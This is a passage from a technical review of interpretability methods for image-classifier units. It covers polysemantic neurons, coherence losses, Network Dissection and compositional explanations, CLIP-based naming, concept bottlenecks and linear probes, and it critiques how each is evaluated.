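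On average across all the units in the layer that met the criterion, the new units reached 114% and 125% of the original activation on images of their intended class and −9% and −21% on images of the other class, and the residual was close to zero. For channel 1660, one new unit closely reproduced the original responses to clocks and barely responded to cauliflowers, and the other did the opposite. The separation wasn't perfect, since a synthetic image optimised to excite the clock unit still contained faint cauliflower patterns.

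The method depends on class labels, so it misses units that respond to two unrelated things within one class. It also misses units whose two triggers activate them through the same earlier units.

### Which losses would penalise such a unit?

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, attributes polysemantic units mainly to networks representing more features than they have units. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores these features as nearly perpendicular directions, so each unit helps represent several of them. Features can also share a unit by accident, even when there are enough units for all of them.

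Hesse and colleagues point out that superposition works best for features that rarely occur together. A loss on the shape of a map can't detect such pairs. The spatial loss, the concentration loss and total variation evaluate each map separately, so if a unit produces a neat patch on a clock in one image and on a cauliflower in another, the penalty is no higher than for neat patches on two clocks. If a network has to share units between features, these losses may even encourage it to pair features that never appear in the same photograph, because a unit for beaks and feet would activate in two separate places on almost every bird and be penalised for it.

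A defender of coherent training could reply that the interpretable CNN's filter loss, besides shaping maps, assigns each unit to one category and penalises its activation on all others. If clocks and cauliflowers were separate training categories, the loss would penalise channel 1660 for activating on one of them. Zhang and colleagues' figures for six kinds of animals support this reply, since the loss made units activate much less on other categories, though they still activated somewhat.

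However, this rule only separates things that belong to different training categories. Zhang and colleagues' experiments put all bird species in one category, so a unit could respond to the crest of one species and the webbed feet of another without breaking the rule. A loss could penalise that unit by comparing what lies under its peak in different photographs of birds, but none of the losses on single units described earlier does this.

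The table shows which kinds of loss would penalise four imaginary units.

| The unit responds to | Loss on map shape | Silence on other categories | Consistency within a category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head and feet in every bird photograph | Yes | No | No |
| Head in some bird photographs, feet in others | No | No | Yes |
| Birds' heads and, in other photographs, cats' paws | No | Yes | No |
| Birds' heads and something absent from the training photographs | No | No | No |

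A network trained with all three losses could still contain the last kind of unit. Researchers might discover its second response only by chance, as with the dog-face unit that fired on a flowered blanket.

### An index of polysemanticity

*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) scores units by whether the image patches that activate them most fall into separate groups. For each unit in the last two stages of a ResNet-50, Gupta and Kumar collect the top 50 patches. They use CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to convert each patch into a list of 512 numbers, and then sort the patches into two to five clusters.

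The index combines three scores. The first, $S$, measures how well separated the clusters are, and the second, $Q$, measures how closely they match the class labels of the images. The third, $D$, is the average gap between the best and second-best match when CLIP compares each cluster with 1,602 short descriptions. A large gap means that a cluster is easy to name.

Each score could be above zero by chance, so Gupta and Kumar also calculate it 20 times on data from which they have tried to remove the structure. They convert the difference, in standard deviations, to a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no better than chance. The index is the product:

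$$\text{PSI} = \hat{S}\cdot\hat{Q}\cdot\hat{D}$$

A unit at chance level on all three scores gets 0.125. Gupta and Kumar found that a randomly chosen real unit scores higher than a randomised one 98.7% of the time in the last stage and 94.0% of the time in the stage before it. (One passage gives 59.9% for the last stage, apparently by mistake.) Index values were also clearly higher in the last stage, which they take as evidence that polysemanticity increases with depth.

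The baseline for $S$ has a problem. Gupta and Kumar describe rotating all 50 patches together in CLIP's space, but a rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so it preserves any clusters. The real and rotated scores should therefore be nearly identical, yet $S$ alone reportedly separated real units from randomised ones perfectly in the last stage. That result is hard to interpret, and the problem also affects the index. The baseline for $Q$, which shuffles the cluster labels, doesn't have this problem.

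The index also doesn't measure whether the clusters have different meanings. Suppose a dog-face unit's patches form one cluster of poodles and one of huskies. Because the clusters are separate, match the class labels and are easy to name, the unit could score as high as a unit that responds to both clocks and cauliflowers.

The rankings are also unstable. Using 40 patches per unit instead of 50 produced a ranking that had a correlation of only 0.42 with the original. When Gupta and Kumar changed the text model for 200 units, the correlation between the old and new values of $D$ was 0.21.

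To test whether the clusters cause the activation, the researchers took ten high-scoring units and replaced the patch at each unit's peak with another one. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15, relative to the unit's typical range. Pasting such a patch elsewhere in the image left activation at the peak unchanged, and replacing the peak patch with one that excites an unrelated unit lowered it. A patch from the unit's other cluster also lowered it, which is surprising because these patches are also among the 50 that excite the unit most. If the unit responds to both things, either patch should excite it. Perhaps a patch excites the unit only in suitable surroundings, which would fit the evidence that units depend on pixels outside the highlighted area.

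### Splitting units without class labels

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the earlier clock and cauliflower study, introduces a method that doesn't need labels. The method starts from a large set of a unit's strongest responses. For each response, it multiplies every earlier unit's activation by its weight to get that unit's exact contribution. A clustering algorithm then groups responses with similar lists of contributions and determines how many groups there are. If there is only one group, the method doesn't split the unit.

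Each group gets a subunit. If an earlier unit contributes clearly more to one group than to the others, that group's subunit receives its whole weight. Otherwise, all the subunits receive equal shares of the weight. In the earlier example, the clock and cauliflower subunits would each get half of the second earlier unit's weight. On a clock, they would have activations of 5.5 and 1.5, which add up to the original 7. No residual is needed, and the network's output stays the same.

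Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE mainly on vision transformers. The next table gives results for the last layer of a DINOv2 network. Similarity is the average similarity between the 100 images that most activate a unit, measured in the network's own representation. Predictability is the correlation across all test images, times 100, between a unit's activation and a prediction based on a single named concept. The last row shows the sparse autoencoder whose units had the most similar top images.

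| | Similarity | Predictability | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3 |
| DUNE subunits | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3 |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9 |

Splitting the weights at random gave much worse results, so the improvement doesn't come only from having more units. But even for DUNE's subunits, a correlation of 0.34 means a single concept explains only about 12% of the variation in activation.

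In one version of the experiment, DUNE split 673 of the layer's 768 units. The number of polysemantic units may be lower, because the algorithm may also separate varieties of one thing, such as dogs seen from the front and from the side.

An ablation gives better evidence that the subunits separate meanings. Bağcı and colleagues used LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images in words, and tried to remove one object from its descriptions. For example, they asked the model whether the image contained a cake, and set to zero every subunit that pushed the answer towards "yes". The object disappeared from 69% of the descriptions, while 56% of the other objects remained. When they zeroed fewer subunits, the object disappeared from 54% of the descriptions and 67% of the other objects remained. Zeroing whole units removed the object from only 19% of the descriptions and kept 78% of the other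 objects.

DUNE handles each unit separately, so subunits of different units may represent the same thing. It also works only on layers that combine values at a single position, including convolutions with 1-by-1 filters. It would have to be extended to handle the 3-by-3 filters of VGG-16.

### What do units do when they respond weakly?

Most methods for naming or scoring units, including Gupta and Kumar's index and location instability, use only the units' strongest responses. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) tested how much of a unit's effect these responses account for. They set each unit of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured how the accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They then ranked the photographs by how strongly each one activated the unit.

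| Photographs, strongest first | Share of the unit's total effect |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 10.2% |
| 5,000 | 31.4% |
| 25,000 | 77.5% |

An auditor who names a unit based on its top 100 photographs ignores more than 98% of what the unit does. Those photographs are only 0.2% of the total, so strong responses have more effect than average ones.

A unit can also respond more weakly to a different kind of object. Unit 136, in the last stage of the network, responds most strongly to snowmobiles, skis and sleds. Many of the photographs that activate it less strongly show dogs or similar animals. The methods that Oikarinen and Weng compared describe it only as a snow unit. Sled dogs may link the two, but someone who knew only that description would not expect the unit to respond to a dog on a sofa.

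A coherent map doesn't show whether a response is strong or weak, because a weak response can be just as compact. If the software scales each map's colours to that map's own maximum, the weak response will also look as bright. The interpretable CNN's mask has a similar effect because it always leaves a patch.

Oikarinen and Weng's solution is to describe a unit by a weighted sum of concepts:

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\,P(c_i \mid x)$$

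$P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ contains concept $c_i$. This probability comes either from labels or from a model that matches images with text. The method chooses up to ten concepts and fits the weights $w_i$ to the unit's activation on all images, including those with weak responses. It then tests the formula on new images. For the last stage of ResNet-50, the average correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.38, compared with 0.12 for *Network Dissection* and 0.19 for the best of the older methods.

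That is still a weak description. Oikarinen and Weng replaced a unit's activation with the prediction and measured how well this preserved the network's behaviour. The average score was 0.07, on a scale where a perfect prediction scores 1 and always predicting the unit's average activation scores 0.

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes units with logical formulas such as "A or B, but not C". *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) builds on this by dividing a unit's activations into five ranges and giving each range its own formula. For each range, the method searches for a formula of three concepts whose labelled regions overlap best with the positions where the activation is in that range.

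In the last layer of a ResNet-18, the lowest activation range had no specific meaning for 93% of 128 randomly chosen units. Its formula was something like "black or blue or grey", which the method also produced for untrained networks. The share was 37% in the second range and at most 1% in the top three. Ignoring very weak responses therefore seems reasonable, but ignoring everything except the strongest does not.

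Some units became more specific as activation rose. Unit 455 responded to streets at every activation level, but in more specific settings at higher levels. Unit 368, by contrast, responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different activation ranges. Within a single image, areas of low activation tended to surround the object marked by high activation, so the faint edge of a patch may reflect context more than the object.

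La Rosa and colleagues inspected the formulas of the 128 units by hand and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts in at least some ranges. Mu and Andreas had found 31% when they looked only at the highest activations. The increase is partly due to a stricter test, which requires the formulas for all five ranges to be related. The judgements are also subjective, as La Rosa and colleagues acknowledge, and the formulas fit loosely, with an average IoU of only 0.09 in the top range. The exact figure isn't reliable, but the comparison suggests that many units that seem to detect one thing do so only when they respond strongly.

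### Coherence over inputs instead of pixels

A loss could directly penalise a unit for responding to unrelated photographs. *Learning Coherent Representations* (Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as coherent if the inputs that activate it are all similar to one another. This kind of coherence does not depend on positions in an image. The definition is modelled on the head direction cell in the brain, which fires when an animal faces in one particular range of directions.

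Let $M_{ij}$ be the activation of feature $j$ on input $i$, which can't be negative, and let $r_i$ be the list of all features' activations on that input. The centre of feature $j$ is the weighted average of the inputs it responds to, and its variance is their average squared distance from that centre:

$$\psi_j = \sum_i v_{ij}\,r_i, \qquad \operatorname{Var}_j = \sum_i v_{ij}\,\lVert r_i - \psi_j\rVert^2, \qquad v_{ij} = \frac{M_{ij}^2}{\sum_k M_{kj}^2}$$

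This measure closely resembles the concentration loss, with inputs in place of grid cells. Suppose a feature responds equally to one clock and one cauliflower, and the distance between these two inputs is 1, the average for all pairs. Each input is then 0.5 from the centre, so the variance is 0.25. If the feature responded only to nearly identical clocks, the variance would be close to zero.

The full definition is symmetrical, so the features that respond to an input must also resemble one another. It also has a covering condition, which requires each input to lie close to the centres of the features that respond to it, and the corresponding condition applies to each feature. The representation is $\epsilon$-coherent if these variances and covering distances are all at most $\epsilon$. Gaukstad and colleagues prove that, under one further assumption, the set of inputs and the set of features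 then have approximately the same overall shape. For example, the features for images of a rotating object should form a circle.

The training loss, COH, scales the distances by their average and penalises the largest values that exceed a target. It limits which inputs can activate a feature together, whereas a sparsity penalty limits how many inputs activate it.

Gaukstad and colleagues first tested COH on autoencoders, networks that compress an input and reconstruct it. They used images of a handwritten 6 rotated to 72 angles, and counted a feature as tuned if its activation was concentrated around one angle. All features were tuned with COH, 63% with a sparsity penalty, and 44% with neither. The reconstruction error was about the same in all three cases.

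When the data was a mixture of rotated 3s and 7s, the network represented the two digits separately in some runs. In others it merged them, so its features indicated the angle but not the digit. Both solutions were equally coherent. COH measures similarity in the network's own representation, so the network can score well by representing 3s and 7s alike. Adding a sparsity penalty reliably kept the digits separate.

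COH could likewise lead a network to use separate units for clocks and cauliflowers, or to represent them so similarly that a shared unit no longer incurs a penalty. In a classifier, the classification loss would discourage the second outcome.

Gaukstad and colleagues also applied COH to the word representations of a small language model with 256 features. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a large language model, to judge whether the ten words that most activated each feature all belonged to a common category. On average, 88 features met this test with COH and none did without it.

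They haven't tested COH on image classifiers. They expect it to be less useful there, because training a classifier tends to make the network represent all images of a class similarly, which leaves little variation within a class for the features to divide up. Applying COH to a convolutional layer would also require deciding what counts as an input. If each input were a whole photograph, COH would compare clocks together with the walls and tables around them. Using a single position in a map instead would bring the comparison closer to what lies under the patch.

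## How does coherence compare with matching units to labelled concepts?

Coherence methods select or train units with tidy maps, and someone then has to look at the maps and decide what they show. In concept alignment, researchers first choose a list of concepts, such as "head", "grass" or "striped", and then measure how well each unit's maps fit each one. A unit can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

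### Network Dissection step by step

*Network Dissection* takes its concepts from Broden, which merges several labelled image datasets. Broden covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

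The method first sets a threshold for each unit. It collects the unit's activations at every position in every image and chooses the threshold so that only the top 0.5% exceed it. It then enlarges every map to the size of the annotations and marks the pixels above the threshold. If $M_k(x)$ is the marked region of unit $k$ in image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the labelled region of concept $c$, the score is

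$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The sums run over all images that have labels of the same type as $c$, which gives one score for the whole dataset. If a unit's best score is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for that concept. To rate a layer, the method counts its unique detectors, so ten units that detect dogs count once.

The IoU cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. If the marked region and the labelled region each cover 1,000 pixels, they need to share only 77 (77/1,923 is just over 0.04). A "lamp detector" could therefore have 92% of its marked region outside the lamps. The cut-off is still far above chance, since two unrelated regions that each cover 0.5% of all pixels would have an IoU of about 0.0025. The best units score far above the cut-off. In an extended version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via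 Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) found units for buses and aeroplanes with an IoU above 0.25, which for two regions of 1,000 pixels means sharing more than 400.

The cut-off is stricter for concepts that cover more of the images. A unit's marked region is always about 0.5% of all pixels. If a concept covers 5% of them, at least 42% of the marked region has to lie on the concept for the unit to pass. If the concept covers more than 12.5%, no unit can pass, even if its entire marked region lies on the concept.

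Raters checked the names given to units in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They saw 15 highlighted image patches per unit and judged whether a name described most of them. For units that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the method's names and 91% of the names other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Zhou and colleagues also report that, for texture units in the last layer, raters accepted 39% of the method's names and 96% of the human ones.

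### Are single units special?

A layer's units are only one way to describe its activations. In a layer with 256 units, any 256 linearly independent weighted combinations of the units' activation maps contain the same information. If labelled concepts matched random combinations as well as they match single units, there would be little reason to name single units.

*Network Dissection* applied a random rotation to the 256 maps in the last convolutional layer of the scene-recognition AlexNet, making each new map a weighted mixture of all the old ones. The next layer can undo the rotation exactly, so the network can still give the same answers, but the number of unique detectors fell by 80%. Smaller rotations removed fewer detectors.

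Zhou and colleagues also checked whether a network can learn from rotated maps. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet with an accuracy of 50.3% and retrained the rest. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original maps and 51.7% with rotated ones. So a network can be almost as accurate with far fewer units that match a concept.

One rotated combination looked like a consistent head detector in its top images, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit. Looking at only a few maps can mislead, as with the unit for clocks and cauliflowers. Rotating a head unit and a wheel unit by 45 degrees produces a unit that responds to both heads and wheels, but its maps stay compact in photographs that contain only one of the two.

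### What affects the number of detectors?

Training choices can change the number of detectors without changing accuracy much. In *Network Dissection*, adding batch normalization to the scene-recognition AlexNet raised accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but sharply reduced the number of detectors. The paper suggests that batch normalization makes it easier for the network to rotate its maps during training. However, among the ordinary networks that Varshneya and colleagues used for comparison, the AlexNet with batch normalization had more unique detectors in its last layer (59) than the one without it (54), though the two networks may also differ in other ways.

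Training without dropout, which randomly switches off activations, lowered accuracy to 49.2% and produced more texture detectors but fewer object detectors. Starting from different random weights made little difference. Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 of the 300,000 training steps.

The training task also affects how many detectors a network has and of what kind. Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than networks trained on ImageNet's objects, probably because recognising a kitchen or a street involves recognising many objects. Networks trained without human labels had many texture detectors but few object detectors. One of these, trained to colour black-and-white photographs, had almost no colour detectors because its input contained no colour.

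Adding units can also produce more detectors, up to a point. Widening the last layer of a modified AlexNet from 256 to 768 units produced many more unique detectors, though the network's accuracy was about half a percentage point lower than a standard AlexNet's. Widening the layer further to 2,048 units added few new concepts.

The concept that labels a unit may change with further training. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network on scenes, 139 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer still matched the same concept. One of the others switched from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. An auditor would therefore have to relabel the units after each update.

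### Combining labels into formulas

Some units match no single label well but match a combination, which the logical formulas of Mu and Andreas can describe. Their algorithm starts with the single concepts that fit a unit best, extends each with AND, OR or AND NOT plus another concept, keeps the ten best formulas, and repeats.

Unit 106 of a ResNet-18 matched "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of three concepts raised this to 0.12, and a formula of ten raised it to 0.17. The longer formula includes baseball fields and tennis and volleyball courts but excludes football fields, so the unit seems to respond to most kinds of sports ground. Across all 512 units, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Part of any such increase is guaranteed, because the search keeps a longer formula only if it fits better.

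A formula can also point to a concept that has no label. One unit's formula was "cradle OR bus OR fire escape". These words look unrelated, but the images all showed vertical rails, which Broden doesn't label. Of the 88 units that Mu and Andreas judged to detect something meaningful, 28 detected an unlabelled concept like this one. Someone who read only the formulas might have called these units polysemantic.

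The usual search checks only a small share of the possible formulas. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed an algorithm that always finds the best one. The usual search had missed the best formula for 9% of units in a ResNet, 23% in an AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet. But the best formulas fitted only slightly better. For the affected DenseNet units, average IoU rose from 0.039 to 0.041. The search is therefore not the main reason most formulas fit poorly.

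The exact search also corrected some misleading formulas. For one unit, the usual search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. That claim has no support, because no image in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room. The exact search applied the exception only to flowers. It took about 96 minutes per unit on Broden, compared with two minutes for a faster version of the usual search.

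Broden allows about 15 billion formulas of up to three concepts, so some will fit a unit by chance. Yan and colleagues compare naming a unit to machine learning in reverse, because it looks for labels that fit a given unit rather than a network that fits given labels. Both searches can overfit. Under Yan and colleagues' bound for simple proportions, the margin of error for these formulas is about 1.6 times as wide as for single concepts. IoU isn't a simple proportion, so this is only a rough guide.

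### Names without outlined images

Adding a concept to Broden means outlining it in many images. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, avoid this by using CLIP to judge which words fit which images. They reduce each of a unit's maps to its average, so that every image has one activation. CLIP then rates 20,000 common English words for each image. In a simple version of the method, the score of word $t$ is

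$$\log p(t \mid B) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

where $B$ is the set of images that activate the unit most. The first term is high if the word fits these images, and the second lowers the score of words that fit almost any image. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of this correction. The version they use in most experiments gives images different weights instead of either including or excluding them.

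CLIP-Dissect was tested on a network's output units, whose correct names are the class names. For 267 kinds of scene that are also in Broden, it found the exact name for 58.05% of the units, compared with 43.82% for *Network Dissection*. But an output unit gives only one number per image, so the test can't show what is lost by averaging a map. Averaging removes all information about location, so scrambling the cells of every map would leave the names unchanged, and the method cannot tell a compact map from a scattered one.

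*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) keeps location information. The user types in any list of concepts, a segmentation model outlines them in the images, and the method then searches for formulas in the usual way. On a dataset with human-drawn outlines, formulas based on the model's outlines fitted units about as well as those based on the human ones. In the highest of five activation ranges, the average IoU was 0.079 with the model's outlines and 0.070 with the human ones. The slightly higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the names are more accurate, because the segmentation model and the unit may confuse the same things.

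### Are the names right?

A common check is to show people a unit's top images and ask whether its label fits them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* shows why this isn't enough. Suppose a dataset has images of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit responds only to the three pets.

| Proposed name | Active images that fit the name | Fitting images that are active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
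| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The first column, which corresponds to the check with top images, doesn't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and the second doesn't distinguish "pet" from "dog". IoU distinguishes "pet" from both, so it gives the right name.

The paper turns this example into two tests for scoring methods. One test removes half of the labels for the correct concept, as if the name were too narrow, and the other doubles the number of labels by adding random ones, as if the name were too broad. A sound method should give a lower score in both cases. Only five of 18 methods, including IoU and correlation, passed both tests. The check with top images never detected the added labels. This also weakens the finding that raters accepted 71% of the names, because some of those names may have been too broad.

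Among the methods that passed, correlation worked best on units whose meaning was known. Its average score was 0.88, where 1 means every correct name scored higher than every wrong one. IoU scored 0.81, and the check with top images scored 0.67. Correlation uses the full range of activations, while IoU depends on a threshold.

Names based on top images can also be wrong because things appear together. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, describe a unit for cartons that a naming method might call "cat", because cats like to sit in cartons. For each top image, they find a similar image that barely activates the unit, such as a cat without a carton. They then subtract what the two have in common:

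$$v = \phi^+ - \gamma\,\langle \phi^+, \phi^- \rangle\,\phi^-$$

Here $\phi^+$ and $\phi^-$ are CLIP's representations of the two images, and $\gamma$ sets how much to subtract. Suppose the first number in a representation stands for "cat" and the second for "carton". If the top image is (0.8, 0.6), "cat" is the better name. If the similar image is (1, 0) and $\gamma$ is 1, the subtraction leaves (0, 0.6), and "carton" becomes the better name.

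Bouanani and colleagues report that this makes names more accurate and more specific, including in a network that classifies skin lesions. Two of their three measures use images that a generative model produces from the proposed name. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, measures of this type favour names that are too narrow. The third, a correlation on real images, doesn't have this problem.

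For convolutional units, this method also averages each map. The map before averaging could help, because a patch of activation on the carton and not on the cat is evidence for the label "carton", though not proof, since the cat may still lie in the receptive field.

### Training units to match concepts

Researchers can train units to match chosen concepts instead of naming the units after training. Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced concept whitening for this purpose in 2020. A concept-whitening layer replaces batch normalization. It makes the layer's units uncorrelated and gives them equal variance, then rotates them so that each chosen unit responds as strongly as possible to example images of its concept. A random rotation, by contrast, destroys most matches between units and concepts.

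Concept whitening needs example images of each concept but no outlines of the concept within them, and it is designed to have little effect on accuracy. It reduces each map to a single number before measuring the response, so its objective doesn't require the map to be compact or to overlap the concept. A unit trained on images of beds could respond to pillows or bedside lamps.

In *Show and Tell*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025) train maps meant to also show where a concept is. Their method, SALF-CBM, is a spatial version of the concept bottleneck model, a network that must base its classification on named concepts. The method adds a layer with one unit per concept to a trained network.

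A language model suggests concepts for each class, 370 in total for the bird species and 4,741 for ImageNet. To estimate where each concept appears in a training image, the method marks 49 points on a 7-by-7 grid, one at a time, by drawing a red circle with a radius of 32 pixels around the point. It then uses CLIP to score how well the concept fits each marked image. ImageNet's 1.2 million training images produce about 59 million marked images.

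The new layer combines the network's existing maps into one map per concept, and training pushes these maps towards CLIP's ratings. For concept $m$ at grid position $(h,w)$, the method maximises

$$\frac{\bar q \cdot \bar p}{\lVert \bar q\rVert\,\lVert \bar p\rVert}$$

where $\bar q$ lists the unit's activations at that position for all training images and $\bar p$ lists CLIP's ratings. The method subtracts the mean from each list and cubes the values, which gives strong matches more weight. Because of the subtraction, a unit gains nothing by always responding at the same position.

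A final layer classifies the image from the pooled maps. If this layer is sparse, it uses only a few concepts for each class, which makes its decisions easier to understand. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Final layer | Network | Birds | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Original | 75.96 | 38.46 | 74.35 |
| Sparse | Concept bottleneck without maps | 74.31 | 43.68 | 71.95 |
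| Sparse | SALF-CBM | 74.35 | 46.73 | 75.32 |
| Full | Original | 76.70 | 48.56 | 76.13 |
| Full | SALF-CBM | 76.21 | 49.38 | 76.26 |

Naming the maps barely reduces accuracy, but this is weak evidence that the names are right. The new layer only computes weighted sums of the original maps, so if the pooling is a plain average, adding a full final layer after it gives the network no abilities beyond those of an ordinary final layer applied to the original maps. For ImageNet, the new layer also has more than twice as many units as the 2,048 in ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, so it could preserve all the information even if the names were random.

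The maps' locations are better evidence. On 4,276 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, SALF-CBM's maps had an average IoU of 58.3%, compared with 53.3% for Grad-CAM and 55.8% for the best of the other methods. SALF-CBM came second on average precision. The version tested used class names as its concepts, so the result shows that the maps can locate whole objects but doesn't test whether they can locate parts or textures.

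Some of the concepts have no clear location. In one example, the network misclassified a traffic light as a parking meter. Benou and Riklin Raviv corrected the answer by raising two concepts in the area of the lights, "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color". A still photograph doesn't show an ability to change colour, so the map for that concept can only show where CLIP associates the phrase with the image.

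### What can each approach find?

The next table sorts units by whether their maps are coherent (here meaning compact and consistent) and whether the list of concepts includes a name for what the units detect.

| | On the list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent map | A bird's head | Half of the head and half of the neck |
| Scattered map | Grass, or stripes | Vertical rails |

Both approaches can find a unit that detects heads. Coherence methods can also find a unit that detects half the head and half the neck, which may be useful for telling species apart by the throat. Concept alignment would probably find this unit too, but mislabel it. Suppose the head and the neck cover 40 pixels each and the unit covers 20 of each. Its IoU with "head" is 20/60, or 0.33, far above the cut-off. The formula "head OR neck" would score 0.5 but cover an area twice as large as the one the unit detects.

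Concept alignment has its clearest advantage over coherence with units that detect grass or stripes. Most compactness measures would reject these units, and the interpretable CNN's mask would delete most of their maps. But an auditor who wants to know whether a bird classifier relies on grass needs to find the grass unit.

Methods that match units to a list of concepts can't identify a unit that detects vertical rails if "rails" isn't on the list. An open-vocabulary method lets the user add the word, but someone has to think of it first. Coherence methods need only images, plus annotated parts for checking consistency. They don't need a list of concepts, but people then have to work out what each unit detects.

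A loss on map shape doesn't penalise the unit that alternates between head and foot, whereas matching to labelled concepts gives it a lower score. If the two parts are equally large, its IoU with "head" is at most 0.33, because half of its activation misses the head and half of the heads get no activation. A perfect head unit could reach 1. The lower IoU could reveal the problem, but the unit still passes a threshold of 0.04 and counts as a head detector.

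### Scoring coherent maps by their concepts

Researchers often use concept IoU to show that a coherence method has worked. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* measures overlap with annotated parts, and Varshneya and colleagues count unique detectors using Broden. But when the labels are compact objects or parts, a compact map is more likely to fit one of them, whatever made it compact, so these scores partly measure the compactness that the methods impose.

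The threshold adds to this advantage. Suppose grass covers 10% of a dataset's pixels and a unit responds only to grass. The threshold marks only 0.5% of the pixels for that unit, so its IoU can't exceed 0.05. A perfect unit for a part that covers 0.5% of the pixels could score 1. A loss that turned grass units into part units would therefore raise the average IoU, even if the grass units had been just as accurate.

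IoU can depend strongly on the size of the regions being compared, not just on meaning. In La Rosa and Gilpin's open-vocabulary study, the average IoU using human outlines was 0.219 in the lowest activation range and 0.070 in the highest, yet earlier work on the same kind of network had found that the lowest range rarely corresponds to anything specific. Very weak activations cover large areas, and so do the formulas that match them, which raises their IoU.

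A fairer comparison would use Broden's categories to report results separately for parts, objects, materials and textures. If a coherence loss adds part detectors but removes texture detectors, the total number of detectors can rise while the network loses units that an auditor would want to find. The correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of a concept would be a useful second measure, because it needs no threshold and doesn't depend on the shape of the map.

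## How do coherent units compare with probes and learned directions?

Coherence methods and concept alignment both evaluate units one at a time. But a network can also represent a concept as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of units, even if no single unit matches the concept well. Researchers find directions by training classifiers on labelled examples or by searching the activations for recurring patterns.

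### Reading a concept from all units at once

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations, leaving the network itself unchanged, to test whether the activations contain some information. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Its spatial form does this at every position of the grid with the same weights, which gives a concept map:

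$$m(i,j) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,A_k(i,j) + b\Big)$$

$A_k(i,j)$ is the activation of unit $k$ at one position, $w_k$ is the unit's weight, $b$ is a constant, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. Using a single unit is the special case where only one weight is nonzero.

Suppose one unit outputs 4 for both heads and wheels, and another outputs 4 for wheels only. With weights of 1 and −1, their sum is 4 for a head and 0 for a wheel. The layer therefore contains a detector for heads alone that a search through single units would miss. PARTICUL's part detectors are also weighted sums, but PARTICUL learns the weights from losses on the shape of the maps, while a probe learns them from labels.

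Net2Vec, which Fong and Vedaldi introduced in 2018, learns one such set of weights for each concept. For 20 kinds of objects, they compared a network's best single filter with a learned combination of filters at outlining the object and at deciding whether an image contains it. The combination did better at both tasks, and they concluded that most concepts need several filters. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) also uses a version of Net2Vec with only 16 nonzero weights, the number that Fong and Vedaldi recommended for objects. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found combinations of similar size, about 19 units, for object parts.

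A probe can copy the best single filter by setting all other weights to zero, so the best combination does at least as well on the training images. This explains part of the advantage of combinations. The comparison is fair only on new images, because fitting 256 weights can overfit more easily than choosing one of 256 filters.

Fong and Vedaldi also found that filters often match several concepts. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, 13 filters had an IoU above 0.15 with more than one concept. Unit 15 matched six textures on validation images: polka-dotted (0.47), honeycombed (0.42), dotted (0.37), chequered (0.32), perforated (0.25) and studded (0.20). These matches don't show that the unit is polysemantic, because all six textures are regular patterns of small repeated shapes. The unit may well detect one thing for which the dataset has six names.

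### Concept activation vectors

A spatial probe needs images in which someone has outlined the concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that needs only example images. To find a direction for "striped", a user collects photographs of striped things and random photographs, then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart by their activations in one layer. The classifier's weights give this direction, called the concept activation vector. In some experiments, 30 images of a concept were enough.

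The vector then serves to test whether a class depends on the concept. If $f(x)$ is the layer's activations for image $x$, and $h_k$ is the score of class $k$ as a function of those activations, the sensitivity of the class to the concept is

$$S_k(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v$$

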